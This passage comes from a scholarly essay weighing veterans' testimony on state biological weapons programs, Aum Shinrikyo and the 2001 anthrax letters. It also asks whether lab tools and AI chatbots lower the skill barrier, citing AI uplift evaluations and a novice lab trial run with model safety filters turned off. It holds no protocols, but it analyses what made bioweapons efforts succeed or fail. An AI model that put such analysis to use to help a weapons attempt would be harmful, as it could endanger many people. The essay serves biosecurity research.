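She called this mistaken because the KGB, the Communist Party and the state-run trade unions had representatives in every facility. She credited certain facility directors and politicians with overcoming the system's effects, and said that fragmentation kept their improvements from spreading. Yet her explanation is closer to his than she allows. One former director told her that he had shielded his facility from political pressure and let his staff solve problems together and communicate with foreign scientists.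 His facility therefore had autonomy, even if it came from him rather than from the size of the program.

Interviewers could test the two explanations against each other. If Hymans is right, institutes that Moscow paid less attention to should have done better, whoever ran them. If Ben Ouagrham-Gormley is right, an institute's results should have changed when a good director arrived or left. Scientists who worked under two directors, or who moved between institutes, would be the best people to ask, because they saw similar work done under different conditions.

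### Iraq

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley counts Iraq's program as a failure because about twenty years of effort did not produce a working weapon. Her book says the program's bombs would probably have destroyed most of the agent they carried. United Nations inspectors give a more mixed account in UNMOVIC's *Biological Weapons Programme of Iraq* (2005).

Iraq began biological work in the 1970s at a dedicated institute, which the government closed in 1978, citing poor results. Some work continued under the security services, but the military program restarted only in 1985, with a small group at a chemical weapons site. The inspectors call the research that followed "successful although hurried". Iraq built its main production plant between March and December 1988 and began large-scale production there in early 1989. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, it began filling weapons, and it later declared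 157 bombs and 25 missile warheads.

Iraq's program took about as long as her book says if the count starts with the first institute. But Iraq needed less than four years from 1985 to begin large-scale production and about five to fill weapons, whereas the Americans had taken about 13 years to reach factory production. The comparison is rough, because the Iraqis started four decades later and could use munitions from an existing chemical program. Still, it shows that the task doesn't always take the "two decades" that the American veterans cite.

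It is also much easier to verify that a bomb was filled than that it would have worked. Inspectors accounted for 128 of the 157 bombs and found traces of biological agents on fragments of the weapons, which supports Iraq's declaration. Nobody used the weapons, and the 1991 war interrupted the program a few months after the filling began. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley may be right that the bombs were ineffective, but that would only show what Iraq had achieved after a hurried start, not what the same people could have done with five more years.

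*Biowarfare Lessons, Emerging Biosecurity Issues, and Ways to Monitor Dual-Use Biotechnology Trends* (Purkitt, 2005) reports that Iraq recruited its first weapons scientists for their ability and sent several abroad for training. By the mid-1980s it was choosing recruits more for loyalty to the regime. Yet the group with the better scientists failed in the 1970s, and the program made its fastest progress after loyalty had begun to matter more. This order of events doesn't fit a simple explanation based on management, such as Hymans's suggestion that the program suffered because the regime replaced professional scientists with party loyalists.

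Fraud may explain the first failure, since Purkitt reports that investigators blamed the poor results partly on extensive fraud by senior managers. Military backing may explain the later progress, or Iraq may have had more experienced people by then. Appointing people for their loyalty could still have harmed the program, but by less than the military's support helped it.

Sources disagree even about how Iraq ran its program. Purkitt calls it loosely run and says its managers held much of the power, while Ben Ouagrham-Gormley stresses frequent and often violent political interference. UNMOVIC adds that from 1987 the program was under the direct control of Hussein Kamel, then head of the special security apparatus. All three could be right about different years, but bad management can't explain much about the program's struggles until scholars agree on what the management problems were.

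Other countries also caused delays. Foreign governments refused export licenses for some of the equipment Iraq wanted, and Iraq told inspectors that this had stalled one line of research. Iraq had an interest in understating its progress, but if its account is true, a scientist in that laboratory would remember a project that never worked, even if he was skilled and the project was well managed.

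### South Africa

South Africa's military started a secret chemical and biological program, Project Coast, in 1981 and ended it in the first half of the 1990s. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley says the program failed before reaching the weaponization stage. Hymans replied in a footnote that it had succeeded at its main assigned task, making assassination weapons, and that death squads linked to the apartheid government had used these weapons extensively. He accepted that the program could not have met more ambitious goals, but argued that the government would have organized it differently if it had wanted to pursue them.

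Historians of the program mostly agree with him about its purpose. Gould (2006), in *South Africa's chemical and biological warfare programme 1981-1995*, lists covert assassination weapons among its aims, along with irritants, incapacitating agents and protective equipment for troops. Bale, in *South Africa Project Coast*, calls the development, testing and use of hard-to-trace poisons against enemies of the state its most characteristic feature. Neither includes killing large numbers of people among its aims. "Main task" may be a little strong, since assassination was one of several aims. But the lack of weapons for mass killing doesn't show that the program failed, because the government never asked for them.

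Some of the evidence is testimony from hearings in Cape Town in June and July 1998, recorded in the Truth and Reconciliation Commission's *Special Investigation into Project Coast*. Daan Goosen, who had run the program's biological facility, testified there that its work included using biological agents to develop assassination weapons, according to the Mail & Guardian. This admission was against his interest because it tied him to a murderous project. The commission could grant amnesty for full disclosure, which made such admissions less damaging but gave him little reason to invent one.

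But Goosen's testimony is about developing weapons and doesn't establish how well the biological ones worked. Bale's "poisons" include chemicals. Tandwa and Gould, in *Verification and Transparency*, say that the full technical capabilities of the program's biological side are still unclear. Hymans may therefore be right that the program succeeded, even if much of its success was with chemical agents.

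Ben Ouagrham-Gormley used South Africa to answer Hymans's argument about autonomy. She wrote that the program's director, Wouter Basson, had complete freedom and used it to drain the program's resources for personal gain. A South African court acquitted Basson of fraud and other charges in 2002. If she is right, the case shows that freedom from political control isn't enough to produce good science, though it may still help a director who wants results. Gould notes that Basson reported to a military committee, so he may not have had complete freedom.

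Purkitt thinks that loose oversight in Iraq and South Africa encouraged corruption, which helped disrupt weaponization. Secrecy makes corruption easier because few people are allowed to see the accounts. This supports Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's claim that hidden programs tend to be badly run. But corruption is not evidence about how hard the biology was, and South Africa's record is weak evidence of how hard it would have been to make a mass-casualty weapon.

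### How the verdict changes with the standard

Alex Spelling, one of the reviewers, wrote that someone using a different method could challenge the view that the American and Soviet programs made no significant gains. He didn't name a method. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley compares what the programs achieved with the time and money they spent, and by that measure the Soviet program did badly. A historian who asked how many people its weapons could have killed would rate it much higher, however wasteful it was.

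The table shows whether each state program met four standards. "Probably" means the answer is inferred from the state's production of harmful agents in quantity, because there is little direct evidence about the less demanding uses.

| Program | Could it assassinate? | Could it contaminate a small area? | Could it cause mass casualties on delivery? | Did it meet military requirements? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
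| United States | Probably | Probably | Yes, according to Ben Ouagrham-Gormley | Largely no, though the Army kept a stockpile |
| Soviet Union | Probably | Probably | Yes with ordinary agents; disputed for engineered ones | Largely no, according to Ben Ouagrham-Gormley |
| Iraq | Probably | Probably | No, according to Ben Ouagrham-Gormley; never tested in war | No evidence that it did |
| South Africa | Yes, according to Hymans, though perhaps mostly with chemicals | Unclear | No, but this was not among its known aims | No, but this was not among its known aims |

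All four programs look like failures or near-failures by the military standard. By the mass-casualty standard, two succeeded, one had an uncertain result and one was probably not trying to meet it. None clearly failed at the two easier tasks.

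## Does the experience of state programs carry over to small groups?

Most public worry about biological weapons concerns terrorists and lone attackers, but the veterans all worked for governments. A small group would have far fewer people and much less support, though it might settle for a result that no army would accept.

### What changes when the program is small

In the table, "overstates" means that applying the veterans' experience directly to a small group makes the group's job seem harder than it is, and "understates" means that it makes the job seem easier.

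| Difference | The small group's position | Effect of relying on the veterans' experience |
|---|---|---|
| Aims | May only want to kill or frighten people | Overstates the difficulty |
| Reliability | Needs one success, not a dependable weapon | Overstates it, unless the group needs tests to learn anything |
| Scale | Needs no stockpile | Overstates it |
| Money | Usually has far less | Understates it |
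| Staff | Has few people, often picked for loyalty | Understates it |
| Time | Rarely has ten undisturbed years | Understates it, if the work takes long practice |
| Secrecy | Must hide from its own country's police | Understates it, though fewer people have to keep the secret |
| Accidents | May accept risks that an institute would not | Overstates the time spent on safety, but understates the cost of losing a key person |

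We cannot simply add up these entries, because dropping one requirement can make another part of the job harder. An army tests a weapon so that commanders can rely on it. A group that needs only one success could do without that assurance, but testing is also how the makers learn whether they have a weapon at all. Philipp Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* describes how the Japanese cult sprayed large volumes of liquid from trucks in 1990, near targets including an airport and the national parliament. Nobody seems to have fallen ill, and the authorities did not notice.

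Secrecy also affects state programs and small groups differently. The Soviet program hid from foreign governments, but the KGB protected it at home, and the American program of the 1960s was legal. A terrorist group has to hide from its neighbors, its suppliers and the local police. It has fewer members who might talk, but it can't recruit openly for the specialists it lacks.

A group willing to risk accidents might save some time by skipping safety training. The staff of Vector spent part of their first five years learning to work under strict containment. But an infection may disrupt a small group more than an institute, where colleagues can take over from a sick technician. A group of five may lose its only microbiologist, or send him to a hospital where staff ask how he was infected.

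### Two arguments from the same experience

Many scholars think that if states with thousands of experts struggled to make biological weapons, a few amateurs will struggle more. Philip Egert, in the roundtable by Eden and colleagues, wrote that Iraq, South Africa and Aum Shinrikyo had less time and money than the superpowers and "never really came close".

This argument assumes that the group is attempting the same job as the state, which may be false for a group that only wants to contaminate a building. It also assumes that the states' troubles came from the biology and not from the size of their programs. Soviet institutes, for example, struggled to pass a process to other institutes they were hardly allowed to talk to, a problem that a group working in one building would not have. Veterans' accounts of such transfers are therefore weak evidence of how long a small group would take. Their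 accounts of learning the work are better evidence, because a small group would have to learn it too.

States were also large enough to make many attempts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a state runs 30 independent projects, each with a 5% chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is 79%. A group with one such project has a 5% chance, so the state's success makes the job look much easier than it would be for the group.

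The same arithmetic, applied to the whole world, shows that some terrorist group may be likely to succeed even if each one would probably fail. If 30 separate groups each had a 5% chance, the chance that at least one would succeed would again be 79%. It would be lower if the groups tended to fail together, for instance because they all followed the same mistaken instructions. Veterans may be able to say something useful about one group's chances, but they have no special knowledge of how many groups will try.

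The opposing argument is that the states' experience doesn't carry over to small groups, because a group doesn't need a stockpile, a military doctrine or repeatable performance, and its members may have had a modern scientific education. This assumes that military requirements caused most of the difficulty. Those requirements may well account for much of the American veterans' two decades, since the scientists had to meet them, but they explain less of the five years at Vector, where the staff were still learning to handle the agents.

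A modern education also helps only if it is in the right subject. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's interviewees found that skill with one organism transferred poorly to another, and a recent graduate may have the same trouble. The group also has to recruit and keep someone with the right training. Many groups have no members trained in biology, so a forecast about "a terrorist group" depends heavily on which group the forecaster has in mind.

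### Would the group want to?

Both arguments assume that a group will keep trying, which Egert thinks is a mistake. He admired Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's framework but said that, when applied to terrorists, it presumes that others would act as "we" would. He wrote that terrorist organizations constantly weigh time, resources and priorities. He could not see why one would spend years on a weapon that might never work when it could do enormous damage with explosives on a date of its choosing. His example, which he admitted was extreme, was the Islamic State's control of a large Iraqi dam in 2014.

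If Egert is right, the small number of biological attacks is weaker evidence of difficulty than it seems. *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019) describes predictions by senior American figures of a mass-casualty attack with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons within five or ten years. About 25 years after Aum Shinrikyo was active, people could check such predictions against events. If a prediction failed, the forecasters could have been wrong about how easy the weapons were to make or about how many people wanted them, and news coverage would look much the same either way.

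Egert also claimed that making biological weapons is "simply physically impossible" without years of undetected, clean electric power. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley agreed that a poor supply could hold a group back, but replied that power shortages had been common in the Soviet Union, whose program still produced weapons. The Soviet case shows that Egert exaggerated the difficulty, and such claims should be checked as carefully as claims that exaggerate how easy the work is.

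### Aum Shinrikyo as a test

Aum Shinrikyo's program is the closest thing to direct evidence. Bleek counts it and the 2001 American anthrax letters as the only two known non-state efforts to make biological agents and spread them through the air. By 1995 the cult had about 10,000 members in Japan and some two dozen properties, and was willing to spend millions of dollars on unconventional weapons.

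Ben Ouagrham-Gormley conceded in her reply to Egert that Aum's organization, resources and stable surroundings meant it "operated more like a state than most terrorist groups". A poorer group constantly on the run seems even less likely to succeed. But Aum also had some of a state's weaknesses, including a leader whom nobody dared contradict. A group with less money whose members could speak more frankly might do better.

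Much of what outsiders know about the cult's biological work comes from its former members. The Japanese authorities focused on the nerve gas, which had killed people. According to Bleek, apparently nobody had questioned key members in any detail about biology until Richard Danzig, the former US Navy secretary, led a study that included interviews with them. Bleek worked on that study in its early stages, so his account and Danzig's are not independent.

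The second edition of *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2012) draws on 25 interviews held in Tokyo between April 2008 and May 2012, many of them with prisoners on death row. The prison limited interviews to 30 minutes at first and later to an hour. It did not allow recording and admitted no more than three researchers at a time. Only two of the researchers spoke Japanese. The team wrote up its notes afterwards and filled some of the gaps with about thirty letters and documents from cult members.

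Twenty of the 25 interviews were with just two men, the physician Tomomasa Nakagawa and the chemist Masami Tsuchiya. Seiichi Endo, who had run the biological program, showed no willingness to talk, and Japanese rules on condemned prisoners also hindered access to him. Hideo Murai, who headed the cult's scientific work, had been murdered in 1995. The testimony therefore has a gap like the one left by the Soviet officers who have not spoken.

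### Was biology harder, or was the biologist worse?

Danzig and colleagues concluded that Aum Shinrikyo's biological program had failed and that its chemical program had been more capable than was apparent from the Tokyo subway attack. They judged that chemical weapons are probably more accessible than biological ones to a terrorist group that wants to kill many people. Danzig attributed the difference to the hands-on feel needed to work with bacteria.

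That may be right, but the scientists in charge of the two programs also differed in how well their training fit the work. Tsuchiya had a master's degree in chemistry and worked on chemicals. Endo had done graduate research on viruses, but his program worked with bacteria, and Danzig and colleagues thought his knowledge of them was more conceptual than practical. He owed his rank largely to his religious standing and his success at raising money, and that rank protected his program when it failed. The comparison between chemistry and biology therefore partly reflects the fact that only Tsuchiya was working in his own field.

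The chemical program also had trouble moving from laboratory to factory, a problem that veterans of state programs would recognize. Tsuchiya could make nerve gas in a laboratory, but the factory the cult built for it never worked as planned. The first edition said the factory had produced a small amount. After further interviews, the researchers withdrew that claim and concluded that all the nerve gas had come from laboratories. Their willingness to correct the error is reassuring, but the error shows that even a careful team can go badly wrong when it relies on a few witnesses.

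Nobody knows exactly why the biological program failed. Danzig and colleagues list five possible reasons for the failure of the cult's first efforts, ranging from a harmless starting organism to a failure to release enough of the product, but they can't choose among them. They say that neither they nor the cult's leaders know how far Endo got in the later work with anthrax. Inside the cult, Endo blamed the spraying equipment and others blamed the bacteria. Nakagawa tried to settle a similar, earlier question with animal tests, but the results left him with some doubt.

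Physical evidence helps here, as it did at Sverdlovsk. Police collected samples after neighbors complained about a smell, but nobody tested them until after the subway attack. Later analysis indicated that the anthrax was a harmless strain of the kind used in vaccines. Bleek thinks Aum most likely failed because it never obtained a harmful organism, and that several other obstacles would probably have stopped the cult even if it had.

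If Aum had no harmful organism to begin with, it had no working process to lose when it moved its operations from Tokyo to Mount Fuji. This makes one common account less convincing, which Egert gives in summarizing Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's book, that the cult failed because it lost tacit knowledge in the move. A lack of skill may still explain why nobody obtained a suitable organism or realized that theirs was useless.

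Like Alibek, Danzig and colleagues thought a group that kept trying could eventually succeed. They compared society's position to Russian roulette, in which earlier empty chambers don't guarantee that the next one is empty. But people learn from a failure only if they can find out what caused it. Aum changed organisms, equipment and methods over several years without finding out why it was failing, partly because secrecy kept it from asking an outsider for a second opinion.

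The researchers suggest, as a rule of thumb, that a chemist needs weeks to make a chemical weapon and a biologist needs months to make a biological one. Their own case doesn't justify so short an estimate for biological weapons. The biologist they studied worked on and off from 1990 to 1995 and failed, and they cite no other biologist who succeeded in months.

### How good are the prisoners as witnesses?

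The former cult members were recalling events from 13 to 22 years earlier, a shorter gap than the American veterans faced but long enough for errors about dates and causes. Nakagawa pointed out that even the number of attacks is uncertain. The cult sprayed its product 20 to 40 times in 1990, which he said could be counted as 20 to 40 attacks, one series of attacks, or no attack, since the product did not work.

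Condemned prisoners also have reasons to shape their stories. Danzig and colleagues considered whether the prisoners would claim that they had merely followed orders. They thought this was not a serious problem, because the men had been convicted long before and several spoke frankly about their own guilt. Such a claim would in any case distort their accounts of who was responsible more than their accounts of how difficult the work was. A bigger concern is that they may have blamed Endo unfairly, because he was not there to answer and a colleague's incompetence is an easy explanation for a shared failure.

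Nakagawa had unusual influence over the published account. He gave nine of the 25 interviews, supplied the chronologies in the appendices and commented on drafts of the first edition. Having a witness check drafts is a sensible way to catch mistakes, but because Nakagawa helped shape the study, its agreement with his letters does little to confirm either. Japan executed him, Tsuchiya and Endo in July 2018, so nobody can question them again.

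The testimony nevertheless has two advantages over most of what state veterans say about terrorists. First, these men had tried to make biological weapons without a state program, whereas Alibek and Patrick were guessing how such an attempt would go. Second, Danzig had long pressed for stronger defenses against bioterrorism, so he had no obvious reason to want to find that the largest known attempt had failed so badly.

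The state veterans' experience probably understates how much secrecy hinders a small group. The veterans describe secrecy between institutes, which slowed them down. For Aum, secrecy limited who could work on the problem at all. Danzig and colleagues found that a few leaders did most of the important work themselves, which kept the secret but shut out people with better skills. They also report that even the expectation of a search led Aum to dismantle equipment and interrupt its work, although the Japanese police were slow and passive.

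### The letters of 2001

In September and October 2001, someone mailed anthrax spores to American news organizations and two senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at the Army's medical research institute at Fort Detrick, had prepared and sent the letters alone. Ivins had spent many years working on anthrax vaccines. He killed himself in July 2008, while prosecutors were preparing to charge him, so the case never went to trial. A committee of the National Research Council reported in 2011 that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the spores had come from.

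If the FBI was right about Ivins, his case conflicts with the conclusion of Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's Russian interviewee that an attacker would need a team. Ivins would have had enough expertise on his own, at least for a crude attack through the mail, and he would not have needed the engineers and test crews who made up so much of a state program.

But Ivins would be a poor example of an amateur. The government had given him years of practice, a well-equipped laboratory and access to the organism. Aum had money and enthusiasm but lacked that experience, and its biological attacks harmed nobody as far as anyone knows. The contrast fits the veterans' claim that practice matters, although two cases can't show how much. Ivins's case also suggests that some kinds of attack don't require know-how shared among a group.

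The letters are often cited in arguments about the lone expert. Daniel Gerstein, a former official at the US Department of Homeland Security, wrote in 2015 that the world was "one rogue microbiologist away" from a potentially devastating attack. Egert replied that no research or weapons program, by a state or a terrorist group, had put the world on that path. The letters don't prove Gerstein right, because they killed five people, far short of Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's mass-casualty standard. But they show that an attack well below that standard can still kill people, frighten a country and shut down offices.

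If the FBI was wrong about Ivins, the letters are much weaker evidence of what a lone attacker can do, because an unknown sender might have had a team, a different laboratory or years of preparation that investigators never found. Using the letters as such evidence therefore means relying on the FBI's conclusion, which may be correct but which Ivins's lawyers never had the chance to challenge at a trial.

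### Have better tools dated the testimony?

The American veterans stopped weapons work in 1969, and most of the Soviet veterans had stopped by the early 1990s. Since then, biologists have gained much better equipment, ready-made kits and companies that do routine laboratory work to order. Some people think the veterans' experience is out of date because these tools and services now do work that once needed a skilled person, a change known as deskilling.

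Some laboratory techniques do come to require less skill. PCR, a method of copying DNA developed in the 1980s, once required a specialist, but hospital technicians now run it every day. Gautam Mukunda, Kenneth Oye and Scott Mohr argued in *What Rough Beast?* (2009) that synthetic biologists, who try to make living things easier to engineer, are deliberately trying to reduce the need for tacit knowledge. If synthetic biologists succeed, a newcomer could do things that used to require years of working beside an expert.

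In *Framing Biosecurity* (2008), Kathleen Vogel disagreed with what she called the "biotech revolution" model, which treats technical progress as something that spreads dangerous abilities by itself, regardless of the people and workplaces that make a technique succeed. Catherine Jefferson, Filippa Lentzos and Claire Marris made a similar case in *Synthetic biology and biosecurity* (2014). They listed as "myths" the claims that synthetic biology is deskilling biology and that cheaper DNA synthesis will make it easier for terrorists to obtain dangerous agents. They also questioned the assumption that terrorists want mass-casualty biological weapons, which is close to Egert's point.

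Ben Ouagrham-Gormley takes the same side. Her book criticizes treating new equipment as a "black box" that anyone can operate whatever their skill. The United States cited her interviews and Vogel's research in a 2015 paper on tacit knowledge for members of the Biological Weapons Convention. But these scholars often build on one another's work, and Vogel and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley interviewed the same veterans, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if five researchers had reached it separately.

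Each side tends to choose examples that suit it. Skeptics of deskilling cite ambitious research, such as the bird flu experiment. Such projects remain difficult because scientists use new tools to attempt things that nobody could do before, but a small group might only want to copy older work. Believers in deskilling cite routine techniques that students can learn quickly with harmless organisms and a teacher in the room. A weapons project has neither, and much of the trouble that veterans report came after the laboratory stage, in scaling up, stabilizing, testing and managing teams.

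Even a large improvement in one part of the work may not shorten the whole job much. Suppose a team needs five years, two of them for laboratory technique, and new tools make that part ten times faster. The job would still take 3.2 years, and it would take three even if the tools did that part instantly.

Better tools can affect the chance of success much more than the time the work takes. Suppose a group has a 10% chance of getting through the laboratory stage and a 50% chance of managing everything else, so it succeeds 5% of the time. If better tools raise its chance of getting through the laboratory stage to 90%, it succeeds 45% of the time, nine times as often, even if the job takes as long as before. These numbers are invented, but they show how the two sides can be arguing about different things. A tool that hardly changes how long an expert team takes can still greatly improve the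 chances of a group that would otherwise have been stuck at the laboratory stage.

Lynn Eden, who introduced the roundtable, left the question open. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's book discusses synthetic biology but not CRISPR, a far easier method of editing DNA that scientists announced in 2012, as she was finishing the book. Eden asked which skills CRISPR would require, which it would make unnecessary, how often it would go wrong and why. Former weapons scientists can't answer those questions from experience, because they left the work before CRISPR existed.

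Some parts of the veterans' testimony are therefore more dated than others. Their accounts of mastering particular laboratory techniques may be badly out of date. Their accounts of managers who hid failures, or of colleagues who could not understand one another's results, depend much less on the equipment of the time. Their accounts of scaling up are probably somewhere in between, because industry now has better equipment and more experience, but a group in hiding can't easily use either.

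People who use today's tools are better witnesses to what those tools can do. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley cites the bird flu experiment. A US advisory board first opposed publishing it, then reversed itself after important details emerged at a World Health Organization meeting of scientists who worked with flu viruses. She wants future reviews of new technology to include such scientists, along with researchers who study how laboratories work.

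## Does AI assistance change what the testimony can tell us?

A laboratory kit does one job, while a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can answer questions about almost any job, including why an attempt failed. That makes it more like an experienced colleague than a piece of equipment. Many of the delays that veterans of the weapons programs describe ended only when an experienced colleague arrived.

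None of the former Soviet and US bioweapons scientists had an AI system to advise them during their weapons work. A scientist who says his team lost two years can often say where it got stuck, but nobody can work out from his account how much of that time a chatbot would have saved. Researchers call the improvement in a person's performance from using an AI system "uplift", and they can measure it only by watching people use the tools.

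### Five years at Stepnogorsk

The Soviet transfer of an anthrax weapon to the Stepnogorsk plant shows what an adviser would have had to supply. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley describes it in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, an undated article for Georgetown University's international affairs journal. The Russian institute that designed the weapon sent the plant samples and extensive instructions. She said on the podcast Hear This Idea that the instructions ran to 400 pages. The plant's staff tried for two years to make the weapon and failed. Scientists from the institute then came to work beside them, and adapting the process to the plant took three more years. The final weapon differed slightly from the institute's design.

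Some of what the visitors brought was probably know-how that could have been written down but wasn't, like the skin oil in Collins's sapphire story. An AI adviser should be most useful for this kind of knowledge, because it has learned from far more text than a person could read and a user can ask it about a particular failure. But it can only provide what people have recorded or what can be inferred from those records. The Soviet designers' own discoveries were secret, so a model trained on public writing could at best have guessed at them.

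The visitors may also have brought physical skills of hand and eye. An adviser can describe what a good result looks like and comment on a photograph, but the learner still has to practice. The podcast's host asked Ben Ouagrham-Gormley whether she would worry about a machine that could look at a dish and tell the user whether the cells were healthy. She doubted that anyone could build one, because it would have to capture tacit knowledge. Her doubt seems too strong, since laboratories already use automated counters to check how many cells in a sample are alive, which is part of what an experienced scientist judges by eye. She has a better case for skills that depend on touch.

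Team knowledge is harder to replace. A chatbot can explain an engineer's vocabulary to a microbiologist, which might prevent some of the misunderstandings that veterans describe, but it can't give five people the habit of working together. It might let three people do the work of five, which would leave less to coordinate. The veterans can't say how much difference that would make, because their programs predated chatbots.

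AI could help with some of the problems of managing a secret program, but not all of them. Aum Shinrikyo could not ask an outsider for a second opinion. A chatbot can give one without the group having to recruit anyone, although the company that runs it may refuse to answer or notice what the user is doing. A chatbot can also advise a leader to reward people who report failures, but a leader who punishes bad news would probably ignore that advice, as he would from a person. The group would also still have to hide its work.

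The three years of adaptation at Stepnogorsk don't fit neatly under any of these headings, since the staff had to learn by experiment how the process behaved in a new place. An AI adviser might have helped them choose better experiments, but they would still have had to run them and wait for the results. If it had saved all of the first two years and half of the next three, the job would have taken 18 months. If it had saved only one year of the first two and six months of the next three, the job would have taken three and a half years. Both figures are invented, and the testimony is equally compatible with either.

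### What the two interviewers think

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley and Vogel have both commented on AI since they finished the oral history. In the podcast, which seems to date from about 2023, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argued that new tools create new problems that people need expertise to notice. One of her former students studied PCR machines and found that they automate only the temperature changes, while people still solve the problems the machines cause. Scientists who use ready-made kits ask one another for help online, and a fix that works in one laboratory often fails in another. A beginner whose experiment fails can't tell whether he or the tool caused the failure.

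Her example from nuclear weapons is less convincing. Iraq and Libya bought centrifuges for enriching uranium, and outsiders assumed that they could use them. The machines turned up still in their crates, because nobody there knew how to operate them. But a chatbot, unlike a centrifuge, can at least try to answer users' questions about how to do the work.

She did not rule out that AI could help someone make a biological weapon, but she wanted analysts to ask whether it would help not at all, by half a percent or by 10 percent, and agreed that 10 percent would be a lot. She said she would worry more about a technology that made living agents behave predictably, since their unpredictability is a large part of what makes the weapons difficult to make.

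In the Georgetown article, she writes that AI-generated instructions can contain serious errors that a non-expert would miss. She argues that even perfect instructions would not give the reader laboratory skill or the judgment to adjust them to local conditions. But she accepts that AI may help experts diagnose and fix problems, as long as they check its suggestions in the laboratory. This concession is important because her own witnesses were experts, which means she is allowing that AI could help the kind of people whose delays she recorded.

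Vogel writes in a short essay from after July 2025 that AI could become a concern for bioweapons development "but that possibility remains distant". She cites no experiment for this. She also writes that AI systems are not useful for evaluating the tacit knowledge involved in weapons work, but there she means analysts who might use AI to judge a foreign program. Her remark doesn't settle whether a chatbot could teach a beginner.

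These forecasts should be treated the same way as Alibek's forecasts about terrorists. Both women know a lot about how people learn in laboratories, but no veteran they interviewed had used a chatbot for the work. Each has also argued for about twenty years that tacit knowledge is important, so it would have been more surprising and more informative if one of them had said that AI removes the barrier.

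### The case against the tacit-knowledge barrier

In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (RAND, 2025), Roger Brent and Greg McKelvey argue that AI developers' safety assessments underestimate the danger because they wrongly assume that making biological weapons requires tacit knowledge.

*Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), a commentary from the University of Virginia, counts know-how as tacit only if people can't easily put it into words, so it stops being tacit once somebody does. The commentary proposes breaking the supposed barrier of tacit knowledge into separate capabilities and asking, for each one, whether a model could put useful guidance into words. To find out which capabilities matter, it examines successful technical projects, including one by a lone attacker without scientific training who taught himself to build a bomb. It also reports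 long dialogues with three models from 2024, judges their guidance accurate, and concludes that such models could already guide a motivated user.

Their criticism of the safety assessments is fair. The veterans' evidence shows that skilled people needed years, but not that the knowledge they lacked couldn't be put into words. A developer who assumes that beginners will always fail for lack of some tacit skill is relying on a claim that nobody has tested for most of the work.

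The evidence that guidance leads to success is weaker. A learner can be told every step of a task and still need weeks of practice to do it. Dialogues can show that a model gives accurate advice, but not that a beginner could follow it or would notice when it was wrong. The bomb-maker's case is also doubtful evidence about biology, because he worked with chemicals, which Danzig thought were easier for a newcomer than bacteria. We also know about him because he succeeded, so his case can't show how many people with the same instructions gave up. This is survivor bias again, but here it would make success look easier rather than harder.

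Ben Ouagrham-Gormley replies to this kind of argument in her article, though she doesn't name the people who make it. She accepts that scientists can put some tacit knowledge into words when they work side by side, but objects to analysts who treat all tacit knowledge that way. She adds the habits of a whole organization to personal and communal knowledge, and says that no single person can have all three.

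Much of the disagreement is therefore about how large each part is. Her definition of tacit knowledge includes things that people could say but usually don't. Brent and McKelvey are probably right that a model could supply some of those, and she is probably right that it couldn't supply all tacit knowledge. Neither side has measured the proportions. The Stepnogorsk staff could have helped with this, because they knew what the visitors had told them and what the visitors had needed to show them. If any of them are still alive, an interviewer could ask how much of the help was spoken, without asking what anyone said.

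### Good answers to written questions

The 2025 Virology Capabilities Test comes closer to a measurement. Virologists wrote its questions, which cover laboratory methods and what to do when an experiment goes wrong. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI systems, reports that OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of expert virologists on questions in their own specialties.

This is good evidence about know-how that people can express but seldom publish, because beginners normally ask older colleagues for help with troubleshooting. It undermines any claim that such advice is available only to people who can join an experienced team. It is poor evidence about the other barriers, because nobody has to carry out the advice. An expert has also already decided which details of the problem to mention, and a beginner may leave out the one that matters.

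Some scores also omit the questions closest to skilled observation. For one recent model, the developers dropped the 172 questions that need images from a 279-question version of the test, leaving 107. Their *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) says that the test measures knowledge relevant to risk, not the ability to carry out misuse from beginning to end.

The September 2026 review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* describes a study in which novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate on eight sets of computer-based tasks as novices with only the internet. For laboratory work, the review still relies on a trial that used models from mid-2025.

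### 153 beginners in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports that trial, the largest of its kind. The researchers recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, with very little laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 of them to have access to the internet and the leading models of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off. The other 76 had only the internet. Everyone worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The staff gave safety training but no technical help.

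The five tasks used harmless materials to imitate parts of building a virus from its genetic sequence. Three of them formed the core sequence, and the researchers had registered in advance that completing all three would be the main measure of success.

| | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers' planning assumption for the core sequence | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Forecast by experts and skilled forecasters | 27% | 12% |
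| Completed the core sequence | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Completed the cell-growing task | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Completed the cell-growing task, among regular attenders | 51 of 64 (79.7%) | 40 of 64 (62.5%) |

The groups differed by one person on the main measure, which is no evidence of an effect either way. Results on the cell-growing task look more favorable to AI. The difference in success rates is statistically significant only among regular attenders, but participants with AI also finished the task about six days sooner, and that difference is significant among all participants. But Hong and colleagues made many such comparisons, so either result could be luck. People with AI generally got further, with a larger share reaching 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

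Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success on a typical task of this kind by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI could therefore have made people somewhat less likely to succeed or more than twice as likely, though the estimated probability of some benefit was about 86%. They chose this analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

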